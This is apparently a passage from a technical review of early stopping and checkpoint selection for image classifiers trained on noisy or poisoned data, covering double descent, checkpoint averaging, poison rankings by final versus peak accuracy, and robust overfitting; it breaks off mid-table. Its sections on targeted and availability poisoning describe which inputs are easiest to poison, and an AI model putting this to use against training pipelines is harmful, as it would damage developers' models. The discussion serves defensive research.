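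The learning rate may also matter. Yuan and colleagues kept it constant in their standard set-up, but many developers reduce it during training. This makes each update smaller and should lower the number of changed predictions whether or not the network is memorising. The rise that Label Wave relies on might then be weaker or missing.

A defender's most realistic option is to take k and the patience from a published experiment on similar data. This is reasonable if small changes in these settings barely affect the result. She can partly check this by computing the chosen epoch for several settings on one saved run. If the epochs are close together, the choice of settings doesn't matter much, although they could all be wrong in the same way.

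Baygorrea and Gomes also show that a signal that works at low noise can fail at high noise. They gave each prediction a "complexity" score, which is zero when the network is completely unsure or completely certain and highest in between. They stopped at the epoch where the average score peaked. The table compares that epoch with the one where clean test accuracy peaked.

| Symmetric noise rate | Epoch with the highest complexity | Epoch with the best clean accuracy |
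|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 31.8 | 3.1 |

These are averages over ten runs. Up to 40% noise, the rule did about as well as established ones, but at 60% and above it lost much more accuracy. At these higher rates, complexity peaked when the network's average confidence reached about 0.6, and by then the network had become confident mainly by fitting wrong labels. Testing the rule only at 20% and 40% noise would not have revealed this problem.

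### Runs without a turning point

In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues say Label Wave isn't suitable when there is little or no label noise, or when strong regularisation keeps the network from learning confused patterns. Test error may then fall throughout training, so there is no turning point to find. They argue that early stopping might not be needed in these cases.

If the smoothed count falls steadily, Label Wave will run to the end of training and do no harm. But if the count rises by chance for a few epochs in a row, the method will stop a run that was still improving. A defender who doesn't know how noisy her labels are can't easily tell such a rise from a real turning point. "Little noise" seems to mean less than 10%, since at 10% the chosen model was still within about half a point of the peak.

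In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found that some networks don't need early stopping even when a fifth of the training labels are random. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled photos and 1,400 photos of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. As smaller or shallower networks fitted the random labels, their accuracy on new photos of cats and dogs eventually fell. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted every random label, and lost little accuracy after that.

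Cars are easy to tell apart from cats and dogs, so a network might memorise them without doing much damage. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the cars and saw the same pattern. This noise is fairly mild, though. With two classes, half of the random labels are right by chance, so if a fifth of the labels are random, only about 10% are wrong. The result therefore mostly extends the low-noise exception of Yuan and colleagues, and doesn't conflict with the drop of more than 20 points that Li and colleagues measured for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise.

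They also solve a simplified model exactly, and find that the best time to stop depends on how strong the part of the model that learns the shared rule is relative to the parts that can fit individual labels. Test error is lowest partway through training for some ratios of these strengths, and for others it falls until the model fits every label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say they can't yet explain why large networks behave like the second case, so a developer can't use the theory to predict whether she should stop training her own network early.

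### Wrong labels that the network learns first

A missing turning point does less damage than a late one. Label Wave assumes that the network learns correct patterns before it fits wrong labels, and most evidence for ordinary label noise supports this. Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on MNIST, and with 40% symmetric noise the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images at epoch 5. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* reports that on CIFAR-10 the network's agreement with the wrong labels first fell, then rose until it matched all of them.

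*Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of noise for which the assumption fails. The errors are concentrated in one kind of example within a class. If a shop labels 80 of its 100 photos of sleeveless dresses "vest" but labels most of its other dresses correctly, the noise rate for dresses as a whole could still be low. Bai and colleagues found that networks memorise these mislabelled examples early in training.

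The reason is the gradient argument from the first section. Most of the sleeveless dresses push the network towards "vest", so it learns the wrong shared pattern. It learns this pattern at the same time as the correct ones, without relying on details of single photos, so its predictions for these dresses could settle early. The number of prediction changes could then reach its first minimum when the network already mislabels every sleeveless dress. A noisy validation set would contain the same mistake and count it as correct. Poisoned data that a network learns early could go undetected in the same way.

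Consistent errors can affect the early epochs even when most labels are correct. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried pair noise, changing 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit. After one epoch, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled images their wrong label. About 19% would have matched even if its predictions hadn't depended on which images were mislabelled, because it was already labelling some images of each digit as the next digit. Yuan and colleagues tested symmetric, instance-dependent and human label noise, so their results give little evidence about errors as consistent as these.

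Stopping earlier doesn't help with subclass-dominant noise, but training longer may. Bai and colleagues found that networks trained for a long time grouped similar mislabelled examples into clusters in their internal representations. Their method, NoiseCluster, uses these clusters to find and correct the wrong labels. A developer who kept only an early checkpoint would lose the information this method needs.

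### Stopping different layers at different times

Another approach is to make the result depend less on a single stopping point. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that wrong labels damage the later layers of a network, those closest to its output, more easily than the early ones. They trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs, froze it up to a certain layer, then reset the remaining layers and trained those on clean labels. They used the final accuracy to measure how useful the frozen layers still were. The usefulness of later layers peaked sooner and then fell further.

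Progressive early stopping trains each part of the network for a different length of time. On CIFAR-10, it trains the whole network for 25 epochs and freezes the early layers. It then resets the remaining layers and trains them for 7 epochs, freezes the next block, and resets the output layer and trains it for 5 epochs. Every stage uses the noisy labels. The table compares the method with ordinary early stopping and with the cross-entropy baseline from a separate comparison in the paper.

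| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary early stopping | Progressive early stopping | Cross-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 82.55% | 85.87% | 84.00% |
| 50% symmetric | 70.76% | 75.87% | 75.51% |
| 45% pair | 60.62% | 62.40% | 63.34% |
| 20% instance-dependent | 84.41% | 86.58% | 85.10% |
| 40% instance-dependent | 74.73% | 77.07% | 77.00% |

Progressive early stopping beats ordinary early stopping by 1.8 to 5.1 points, and its results vary less between runs in four of the five cases. But the cross-entropy baseline also beats ordinary early stopping in all five, which suggests that ordinary early stopping was a weak comparison. Progressive early stopping beats the baseline by less than 2 points, and under pair noise it scores almost 1 point lower. The two comparisons may use different training schedules, so the benefit is uncertain. The paper's much higher headline results,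 such as 87.45% at 50% symmetric noise, come from a further step that retrains the network on examples whose labels match its predictions.

The method also replaces one choice of epoch with three. Bai and colleagues used 25, 7 and 5 epochs for every type of noise on CIFAR-10, so the numbers may need little tuning for a given dataset. But for CIFAR-100 they trained the whole network for 30 epochs instead of 25, so a defender with a new dataset would have to guess.

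### Averaging checkpoints and post-hoc reversal

A developer can also combine many checkpoints into one model, either by averaging the weights from several epochs of one run or by ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks.

Ranjan and colleagues found that the best epoch for a single network can be far too early for an ensemble. They trained eight networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with human-annotated labels, about 40% of which were wrong. A single network had its lowest test error at about epoch 5. They also averaged the weights of all checkpoints up to a given epoch within each run, and combined the eight averaged networks into an ensemble. The ensemble's test error was lowest at about epoch 60. They call this post-hoc reversal because an operation applied after training reverses which of two epochs has the lower test error.

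A vote among seven networks shows how this can happen. Suppose each network classifies 75% of images correctly at epoch 5, and they all make the same mistakes because none has learned the harder patterns. The vote is then also right on 75%. Suppose each network is right on only 65% of images by epoch 60, but its mistakes come from memorised labels and fall on different images in each network. If the mistakes are independent, at least four of the seven networks will be right on 80% of images. Epoch 60 is then 10 points worse than epoch 5 for a single network but 5 points better for the vote. The mistakes of real networks overlap much more, so the actual gain is smaller.

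The measurements are consistent with this account. Predictions for mislabelled images switch often, so averaging over epochs partly cancels the influence of these images while keeping the patterns in correctly labelled ones. In the epochs where the reversal occurred, weight averaging made the model fit the correctly labelled training images better and the mislabelled ones worse.

Ranjan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the epoch by the score of the combined model. The next table compares the test errors from this method with those from the usual practice of choosing the best epoch for a single network and averaging afterwards.

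| Dataset | Single network | Weight average, epoch chosen for the single network | Weight average, epoch chosen for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% human errors | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% human errors | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% |
| Satellite images (land use) | 43.20% | 42.69% | 39.92% |

The errors look high because the test labels are noisy too. If the human labeling errors, which affect 40% of labels, were symmetric, the 2.0-point improvement from choosing a better epoch would correspond to about 3.6 points of clean accuracy. Human errors aren't symmetric, so this is only a rough conversion. With correct labels, the choice of epoch made no difference.

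Choosing the epoch this way still requires a validation set, and Ranjan and colleagues used one with noisy labels. Averaging makes the choice easier, because the curves for averaged models are much smoother than those for single networks and fall less after their peak. A defender without held-out data could average the weights of all her checkpoints, though the averaged model may be somewhat past its peak. This needs only one training run, whereas an ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computing power to train and to use.

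Averaging doesn't combine well with Label Wave, which is designed to find the epoch where a single network is best. On the CIFAR-10 labels with about 40% human errors, Label Wave would end training at around epoch 5, before the later checkpoints that improve the average. A developer who plans to average should therefore train past the best epoch for a single network. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that every checkpoint shares, such as those from subclass-dominant noise or a backdoor.

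## What the average hides in a single training run

A method for choosing an epoch is useful only if some of the run's checkpoints are better than others, which the last-epoch average doesn't show. For example, three invented runs of 200 epochs could all average 70% accuracy over the last ten. The flat run reaches 70% early and stays there. The falling run peaks at 85% at epoch 40, drops to 70% by epoch 190 and then levels off. The alternating run switches between 60% and 80% from one epoch to the next during the last ten, and never exceeds 80%.

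| Run | Accuracy of the final checkpoint | Best accuracy in the run | Standard deviation over the last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Falling | 70% | 85% | 0 |
| Alternating | 60% or 80% | 80% | 10.5 points |

A developer who keeps the final checkpoint gets a 70% model from the flat run or the falling run. The alternating run gives her a 60% or an 80% model, depending on whether training ends on an odd or an even epoch. If her application needs at least 65%, she has a one-in-two chance of getting an unusable model from that run.

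She can do better if she has some way to compare checkpoints. No checkpoint in the flat run exceeds 70%, so choosing among them gains her nothing. In the alternating run, even 1,000 held-out examples with 40% symmetric label noise would let her tell the good epochs from the bad ones and deploy an 80% model. Their accuracies on the noisy labels would be about 49% and 38%, a gap of five standard errors. She could get 85% from the falling run, but only if she saved the checkpoints around the peak and can locate it with her validation data.

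A standard deviation over the last ten epochs would reveal the alternating run, but it wouldn't distinguish the flat run from the falling one, since both are steady by then.

### Selection loss and late change

Reporting peak accuracy next to the average would show that the falling run fell by 15 points. It still wouldn't show how many of those points a developer could have kept. That depends on the checkpoint she would have chosen, so it helps to split the gap in two:

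$$a_{\max} - \bar{a} = (a_{\max} - a_s) + (a_s - \bar{a}),$$

where $a_{\max}$ is peak accuracy, $a_s$ is validation-selected accuracy and $\bar{a}$ is the last-epoch average. The first bracket is the selection loss, the accuracy she misses because her rule didn't find the best epoch. The second is the late change, which is how much better her chosen checkpoint is than a typical one from the end of the run.

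The table applies three selection rules to the falling run:

| How the developer chooses | Accuracy of her checkpoint | Selection loss | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best noisy validation accuracy among all saved checkpoints | 84% | 1 point | 14 points |
| Best training accuracy | 70% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Noisy validation with a patience of 1, which ends the run at a chance dip in epoch 4 | 62% | 23 points | −8 points |

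Choosing by training accuracy always returns the last checkpoint, because training accuracy keeps rising. Training for a fixed number of epochs has the same result. Toner and Storkey note that most papers that introduce robust losses appear to do this, without early stopping. This is harmless if the loss keeps test accuracy flat, but if test accuracy falls, almost all of the gap between the best and last checkpoints is selection loss.

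Some results from earlier sections can be split this way, with accuracy at the end of training replacing the average where necessary. When Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point with weak labels, the selection loss was about 10 points of performance gap recovered and the late change was about 5, so poor selection accounted for most of the total gap. In Capstick and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, noisy validation data was enough to locate the peak, so nearly all of the 25-point gap for standard training was late change.

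Late change is negative when the chosen checkpoint is worse than those at the end, usually because the developer stopped while the run was still improving or during a temporary dip. For example, in Toner and Storkey's CIFAR-10 results, noisy stopping had a late change of about −5 points with forward-corrected cross-entropy and asymmetric noise. Small negative values also arise by chance when the curve is flat.

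Selection loss can't be negative, and the luck that inflates peak accuracy can add about a point to selection loss even when all checkpoints are equally good. A selection loss of about a point is therefore weak evidence that a better rule would have helped.

### Run length and learning rate

Late change also depends on the length of the run. The final window of the falling run averages 70% at 200 epochs, but it might have averaged 82% if the developer had planned the run for 60 epochs, or 77% if she had planned it for 100. Her chosen checkpoint from near the peak would be the same 84% model in each case, so the late change would grow from 2 points at 60 epochs to 14 at 200.

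*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) measured curves of this kind for image networks of different widths, trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit all the training labels, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was better. In networks too small to fit the labels, test error kept falling. A longer schedule would therefore lower the last-epoch average accuracy of a medium-sized network and raise it for a small one.

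When the learning rate is cut near the end of training, the weights barely move afterwards, so the last ten checkpoints are nearly identical and the standard deviation across them is close to zero.

If the developer of the alternating run cut the learning rate just before epoch 191, accuracy might settle near 60%, near 80% or somewhere else, and she would report it with a tiny error bar. The published figure would no longer show the instability, although cutting the rate one epoch earlier might have produced a very different model.

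Accuracy can also fall after the learning rate is cut. Tanaka and colleagues saw accuracy decline only at the lower of their two learning rates, so a cut can allow memorisation to start. Whether the decline shows in the average depends on how many epochs remain after the cut.

In *Forget Me Not*, Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) provide indirect evidence of how similar late checkpoints are. They averaged the predictions of several checkpoints from the end of a run, which helps only if the checkpoints make different mistakes. With correct training labels, this combination scored 78.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.9% for a single early-stopped network. On TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, the scores were 65.6% and 65.3%. The combination had little or no advantage over the single network, so the late checkpoints were probably very similar.

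With simulated label noise on CIFAR-100, the combination beat the early-stopped network by about 6 to 9 points. Late checkpoints may differ more when the labels are noisy, or each may have been better than the early-stopped one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the learning rate.

### When test error falls a second time

Nakkiran and colleagues found that in their large networks, unlike their medium-sized ones, test error fell, rose until the network had fitted almost all the training labels, and then fell again. They call this epoch-wise double descent. Average test accuracy is low over a window in the middle of such a run, but may be high over a much later window.

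*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains the second fall in error by treating total error as the sum of two curves that reach their minimum at different epochs. Suppose the part of the model that learns quickly contributes 8 percentage points of error at epoch 20 and 15 from epoch 100 onwards, because it has overfitted. The part that learns slowly contributes 20 points at epoch 20, 18 at epoch 100 and 8 at epoch 1,000. Total error is then 28%, 33% and 23%. It rises at first because the fast part's error grows by more than the slow part's error shrinks, and it falls later because the slow part is still improving.

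Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, tested when the second fall matters. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% label noise and ten random seeds per setting. At the standard width:

- With no label noise, test error fell throughout training.
- With 2.5% to 5% noise, it fell, rose and fell again, and was lowest at the end.
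- With 10% noise, it also fell twice, but the first minimum was lower.

Early stopping with a short patience finds only the first minimum. That minimum is the right choice at 10% noise but the wrong one at 2.5% to 5%, where the late change would be negative. At 2.5% noise, the rise between the minima was about the size of the random jitter, so a developer could easily miss it.

The noise rate alone doesn't determine which minimum is lower. Nakkiran and colleagues say that with 10% noise, test error can be lower at the end of training than at its first minimum, the opposite of what Stephenson and Lee found. The two studies trained their networks differently, including using different optimisers for the ResNets. Network size also matters. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that, with 20% noise, test error fell a second time in wider networks, but in those below a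 certain width it did not do so within 4,000 epochs.

The second fall can also come very late. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. In the largest, the run had three phases:

| Epochs | What the largest network was fitting | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Correctly labelled examples only | Falls |
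| 100–7,000 | Wrong labels as well | Rises |
| 7,000–100,000 | Wrong labels already well fitted | Falls |

Test loss did not fall a second time in the two smaller networks within a million epochs. For the largest network, a ten-epoch window at epoch 200 or 300, where many label-noise papers end their runs, would lie in the phase when test loss was rising. But Kubo and colleagues used a very low learning rate, so their epoch counts don't carry over to ordinary schedules. Test loss can also rise without a fall in accuracy if the network assigns higher probability to its wrong predictions.

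Suppose the developer continued the falling run to epoch 2,000 and accuracy recovered to 80%. The average would rise from 70% to 80%, and the late change of her 84% checkpoint would shrink from 14 points to 4. If accuracy recovered to 88% instead, the average would equal the peak, and her checkpoint would have a selection loss of 4 points and a late change of −4.

Finishing the last layer's training separately can make the result depend less on the window. Stephenson and Lee took the network at each epoch and replaced its final-layer weights with the values that a formula estimated they would eventually reach. This removed the double descent, and with label noise it also lowered test error compared with ordinary training.

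*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features with clean labels was more accurate than the network's own output. The features therefore contained information that the last layer wasn't using. Removing the label noise removed the double descent in that experiment.

### Steady accuracy with changing predictions

Averaging over test examples conceals changes even when the accuracy curve is perfectly flat. Stern and colleagues measure these changes by comparing an earlier epoch e with the final epoch E. The forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of test examples that the network classified correctly at epoch e and gets wrong at the end. $L_e$ is the share it got wrong at epoch e and gets right at the end. Final accuracy is then

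$$a_E = a_e + L_e - F_e.$$

In the flat run, $L_e$ and $F_e$ are equal but not necessarily zero. If the network forgets 8% of the test examples between epochs 150 and 200 and learns a different 8%, accuracy stays at 70% while 16% of the examples change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At most 60% of the examples can change, which happens if the two checkpoints have no mistakes in common.

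The same applies within the last ten epochs. An average of 70% could mean that all ten checkpoints are right on the same 70% of examples and wrong on the rest. It could also mean that each example is right at exactly seven of the ten, in which case one checkpoint would be right and the other wrong on an average of 47% of examples for any pair. Whether a user's photo is classified correctly depends on the choice of checkpoint only in the second case.

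Stern and colleagues found substantial forgetting in ordinary training without label noise, including runs where test accuracy rose throughout. The final network got many examples wrong that it had gotten right for much of the run, so random fluctuation doesn't explain the forgetting. On ImageNet, larger networks forgot more than smaller ones although their accuracy was about the same. In runs with double descent, the examples that the network learned during the second rise in accuracy were often not the ones it had forgotten earlier. Two checkpoints with the same accuracy, one before the dip and one after, can therefore get different examples right.

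Some of what the network forgets can be recovered. Stern and colleagues combined the final network's predictions with those of earlier checkpoints that had been right on forgotten examples. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, the combination reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for a single early-stopped network. The method needs validation data to choose the checkpoints and how much weight to give each one. The results are means over random splits into validation and test data, which suggests that the validation labels were correct. The gain might be smaller with only noisy labels.

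Overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one class. With ten equally common classes, an accuracy of 70% could mean 70% on each class, or about 78% on nine of them and zero on the tenth. If accuracy on cats falls from 70% to 34% during training while accuracy on each other class rises by 4 points, the overall curve stays at 70%. Such failures are more likely when label noise affects some classes more than others. If more than half of the cats were labeled "dog", a network that learned the labels well would call most cats dogs, and this would lower overall accuracy by at most 10 points.

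### How consistently networks classify a given input

Targeted poisoning depends on the prediction for a single input, so variation between inputs matters a great deal to it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, asked why some test inputs are easier to poison than others. The revised version of the study, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures how consistently a network classifies each input when it trains on clean data. The measure is ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA:

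$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{m,n}(x) = y\right],$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the network from initialisation m at epoch n, x is the test input and y its true class. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 initialisations and 40 epochs, so each input's EPA is the share of correct answers among 4,000 predictions.

They then picked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. Each attack imperceptibly altered 1% of the training images to make the network assign one of these test images to a chosen wrong class. They tried all nine wrong classes for each image and trained eight networks for each pairing, which made 72,000 attacks. For plane images, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time when EPA was high and 93.8% when it was low.

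Part of that difference may not be due to the poison, because clean networks already misclassify many low-EPA images. In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and wrong class because the clean network already predicted the wrong class. A smaller experiment on making networks misclassify planes as birds largely avoids this problem by using only lower-EPA images that the clean network classified correctly with over 98% confidence at the final epoch.

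| Planes | Confidence in the true class at the final epoch | Average EPA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 99.85% | 99.6% | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 99.99% | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The vulnerable images differed from the others in their training history. An EPA of 92.5% means that a network was wrong about an image in three of its 40 epochs on average. At the final epoch, the two groups looked alike, except that the network was slightly more confident about the vulnerable images. A last-epoch average would most likely count both groups as fully correct.

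EPA doesn't show when those three wrong answers occurred. The network could have been wrong in the first three epochs of every run, before it had learned the image, or occasionally throughout training. An EPA of 50% could mean that half of the networks were always right, or that every network was right half the time. The measure therefore shows that an input is hard to learn consistently, but not that its prediction changes near the end of training.

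EPA also predicts attack success better for extreme inputs than for typical ones. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.14 for the attack in the main experiment and −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, the relationship did not hold. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of high-EPA images and 25% of low-EPA images, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned too little from 500 images per class for their training history to be informative.

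Their results also differ by class. Clean networks correctly classified 82.7% of cats and 85.7% of dogs. Xu and colleagues describe these as among the weaker classes, and both were generally easier to poison. Attacks on cats succeeded 92% of the time even when they aimed for the wrong class that was hardest to induce, compared with 57% for planes.

A defender can't easily use EPA, because it requires many training runs on clean data and the true label of each input. Xu and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the true label with the network's most common prediction, but it still needs the clean runs, and a defender with enough clean data for those could train on it instead. EPA is more useful to researchers, who can use it to check whether an attack still works on the inputs that are hardest to poison.

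## How the reporting rule changes which attack or defence looks best

After its peak, accuracy falls further with some methods than with others, so ranking methods by their accuracy at the end of each run can give a different order from ranking them by their best epoch. This has happened with both attacks and defences, and in at least one comparison the order reversed completely.

### Poisons ranked by final and by peak accuracy

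In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained the image network ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The poisons were all availability poisons, which slightly alter every training image but leave the labels correct. They recorded clean test accuracy at the final epoch and at the best epoch, with lower accuracy indicating a stronger poison.

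They tested three kinds of poison. Error-maximising poisons alter each image so that an already trained network misclassifies it, and more optimisation steps usually make the alteration more misleading. Error-minimising poisons make each image very easy to fit, so the network can fit it without learning much about what it shows. Synthetic poisons add a random pattern to every image of a class, such as four coloured patches or independent noise at each pixel. The table gives seven of the 25, with their ranks among all 25.

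| Poison | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy | Rank by final | Rank by peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 8.15% | 57.30% | 1 | 15 |
| Four coloured patches per class | 11.45% | 24.51% | 2 | 1 |
| Error-maximising, 100 steps | 11.59% | 45.02% | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel noise per class | 11.64% | 66.58% | 4 | 16 |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 19.19% | 33.22% | 9 | 4 |
| Sixteen coloured patches per class | 20.32% | 24.54% | 10 | 2 |
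| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 32.83% | 33.77% | 15 | 5 |

The 250-step poison is the strongest by final accuracy, but by peak accuracy it is 12 points weaker than the 100-step one. The coloured patches and the pixel noise have final accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, but their peak accuracies are 42 points apart.

Across all 25 poisons, the rankings by final accuracy and by peak accuracy have a correlation of 0.53. Most of that correlation comes from five weak poisons that leave final accuracy above 60%. Among the other 20, the correlation is only 0.10, so one ranking barely predicts the other.

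Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' conclusion that stronger adversarial attacks don't make stronger poisons also depends partly on the reporting rule. Peak accuracy supports it, falling from 83.4% to 45.0% as the number of steps rises from 10 to 100, then rising to 57.3% at 250 steps. But final accuracy falls each time, from 61.8% to 11.6% to 8.2%, which suggests that more steps do make the poison stronger. They also made the 10-step and 100-step poisons with a larger network than the 250-step one, so the difference in peak accuracy may come from the network rather than the number of steps.

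Their other evidence holds under both reporting rules. An attack that combined colour changes, spatial distortion and pixel changes misled four networks on 91% of images on average. The same attack hardly worked as a poison, because accuracy was about 80% both at its peak and at the end of training.

### The case for peak accuracy, and its limits

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that researchers should judge poisons by peak accuracy, because a low final accuracy doesn't help an attacker if the victim can stop training early. With the 250-step poison, a victim who stopped at epoch 8 would get 57.3% accuracy, compared with 8.15% at the end of training. They call the poison seven times less effective at epoch 8, which is the ratio of the two accuracies, but that ratio overstates the change. If an unpoisoned network would reach about 94%, the poison lowers accuracy by 86 points at the end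 of training and by 37 points at epoch 8, so a little under half of the damage remains.

They also point out that early stopping is a passive defence. A developer who has never heard of poisoning would still keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so a poison is useful only if it still works on that checkpoint.

Poisons that the network fitted sooner had lower peak test accuracy. Fitting speed was measured by the epoch at which training loss first fell below 0.5, an arbitrarily chosen threshold. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) suggests a reason. Early in training, the network learns both what the images show and the planted pattern, but later it learns only the pattern. If it fits the pattern within the first few epochs, it has less time to learn what the images show.

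A victim can stop at the peak only if she has a reliable way to recognise it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues count it as an advantage that early stopping needs no new data. But when the attacker has altered every image, the victim's held-out images are poisoned too, so accuracy on them is not a reliable guide to when to stop.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) shows the size of this effect. For five poisons on CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 99.98% and 100% on poisoned validation images but between 10% and 15% on clean images. A victim who chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on the poisoned images would probably keep a late one, with clean accuracy close to the published final figure.

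Zhu and colleagues also list final and highest accuracy for nine poisons, and the two measures again rank them differently. On ResNet-18, an error-maximising poison ranks first (most damaging) by final accuracy (7.2%) but seventh by highest accuracy (62.0%). A poison designed to survive adversarial training ranks last by final accuracy (25.3%) but fourth by highest accuracy (41.5%). The highest accuracy is the best from four runs with different starting learning rates, so a victim would need a reliable signal to choose both the learning rate and the epoch.

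The effect of the reporting rule also depends on the network. With per-class pixel noise, ResNet-18 finished training at 11.0% accuracy, while DenseNet121, another standard image network, finished at 80.6%. Early stopping could recover almost nothing with DenseNet121, because its highest accuracy was 80.8%.

How much weight an attacker should give to each figure depends on her victims. Suppose a victim has trusted data with probability p and then reaches the peak, and otherwise ends up with the final accuracy. The expected accuracy is

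$$a_{\text{final}} + p\,(a_{\max} - a_{\text{final}}).$$

If a fraction p of victims can recognise a good checkpoint and the rest keep the final one, their average accuracy in percent is 8.15 + 49.15p under the 250-step poison and 11.59 + 33.43p under the 100-step one. The 250-step poison therefore does more damage only if p is below about 22%. The four coloured patches do more damage than the 250-step poison once p exceeds 9%, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that such patches are slightly visible. The poisons differ much more in peak accuracy than in final accuracy, so peak accuracy matters even if most victims lack trusted data.

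A victim may also be able to tell that she needs trusted data. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier, which is too simple to recognise objects well, reached 46.5% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. On images with pixel noise added by class, a linear classifier got 49,963 of 50,000 right. They recommend treating a dataset as poisoned if a very simple network fits more than about 70% of it. A victim can learn from this test that she shouldn't rely on her held-out images, but she would still need some clean photos from another source to find the best epoch.

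*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* proposes a measure of when a network has begun to learn the planted pattern. If this measure works reliably on new poisons, a victim could get near peak accuracy without any clean data, which would strengthen the argument for judging poisons by their peak accuracy.

### Robust overfitting and the credit given to new algorithms

The best-known case among defences comes from adversarial training, which protects a model against altered test inputs. Unlike the robust training discussed so far, it starts with clean training data. In the basic version, the developer searches, usually in about ten steps, for the small change to each training image that most raises the network's loss, then trains on the changed images. Researchers measure robust error, the share of test images that the model gets wrong when an attacker changes them the same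 way.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran this method for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a large network, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Robust error also rose by 6.6 points on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, and by 22.8 points on ImageNet, where they continued training a published model.

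The choice of checkpoint affected comparisons between algorithms. TRADES, a method that balances robust error against ordinary error, had the best published results on several benchmarks. Its robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, an apparent improvement of 8 points over the 51.4% for basic adversarial training. But the released TRADES code cut the learning rate after epoch 75 and stopped after epoch 76, the point at which Rice and colleagues found the lowest robust error when they ran TRADES for 100 epochs.

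When they also chose the best epoch for basic adversarial training, it reached 42.3% with the same type of network and test attack as TRADES. This was slightly better than TRADES, so the choice of epoch could explain the whole 8-point improvement. They conclude that early stopping alone can match the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms. They tested this most directly against TRADES, but a method that matches the leading result also matches the weaker ones.

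They also trained TRADES on the longer schedule, which allows a comparison under each rule. Their version of the test attack was slightly stronger, so the best figures here are a little higher.

| Method | Best robust error of any epoch | Mean robust error over the last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

Basic adversarial training has an error 1.8 points lower than TRADES at the best epoch but 0.8 points higher at the end. The difference at the end may not be real, because the paper also gives the final TRADES error, 50.6%, next to a best error of 44.1% from the weaker test attack. If the final figure comes from that attack too, the two methods are about level at the end.

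### Why validation worked for adversarial training

These best figures used the test set to choose the epoch, so Rice and colleagues checked whether a developer could find a good checkpoint without it. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a smaller network than before. The checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the held-out images had 46.9% robust error on the test set, 0.2 points higher than the best checkpoint in the run (46.7%).

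When the attacker acts only once the model is in use, nobody has tampered with the training data and the held-out labels are correct. The developer can therefore choose a checkpoint by attacking the held-out images with the same method that researchers use on the test set. A victim of data poisoning usually has no clean images to use for this.

The developer also has to measure robust error when choosing a checkpoint. In the main CIFAR-10 run, error on unaltered test images fell slightly between the best epoch and the end, from 13.9% to 13.4%, while robust error rose by 8 points. Using ordinary validation accuracy, she would have chosen a checkpoint from the end of the run.

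Rice and colleagues then tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, each with the best setting they could find:

| Remedy | Best robust error | Mean over the last five epochs |
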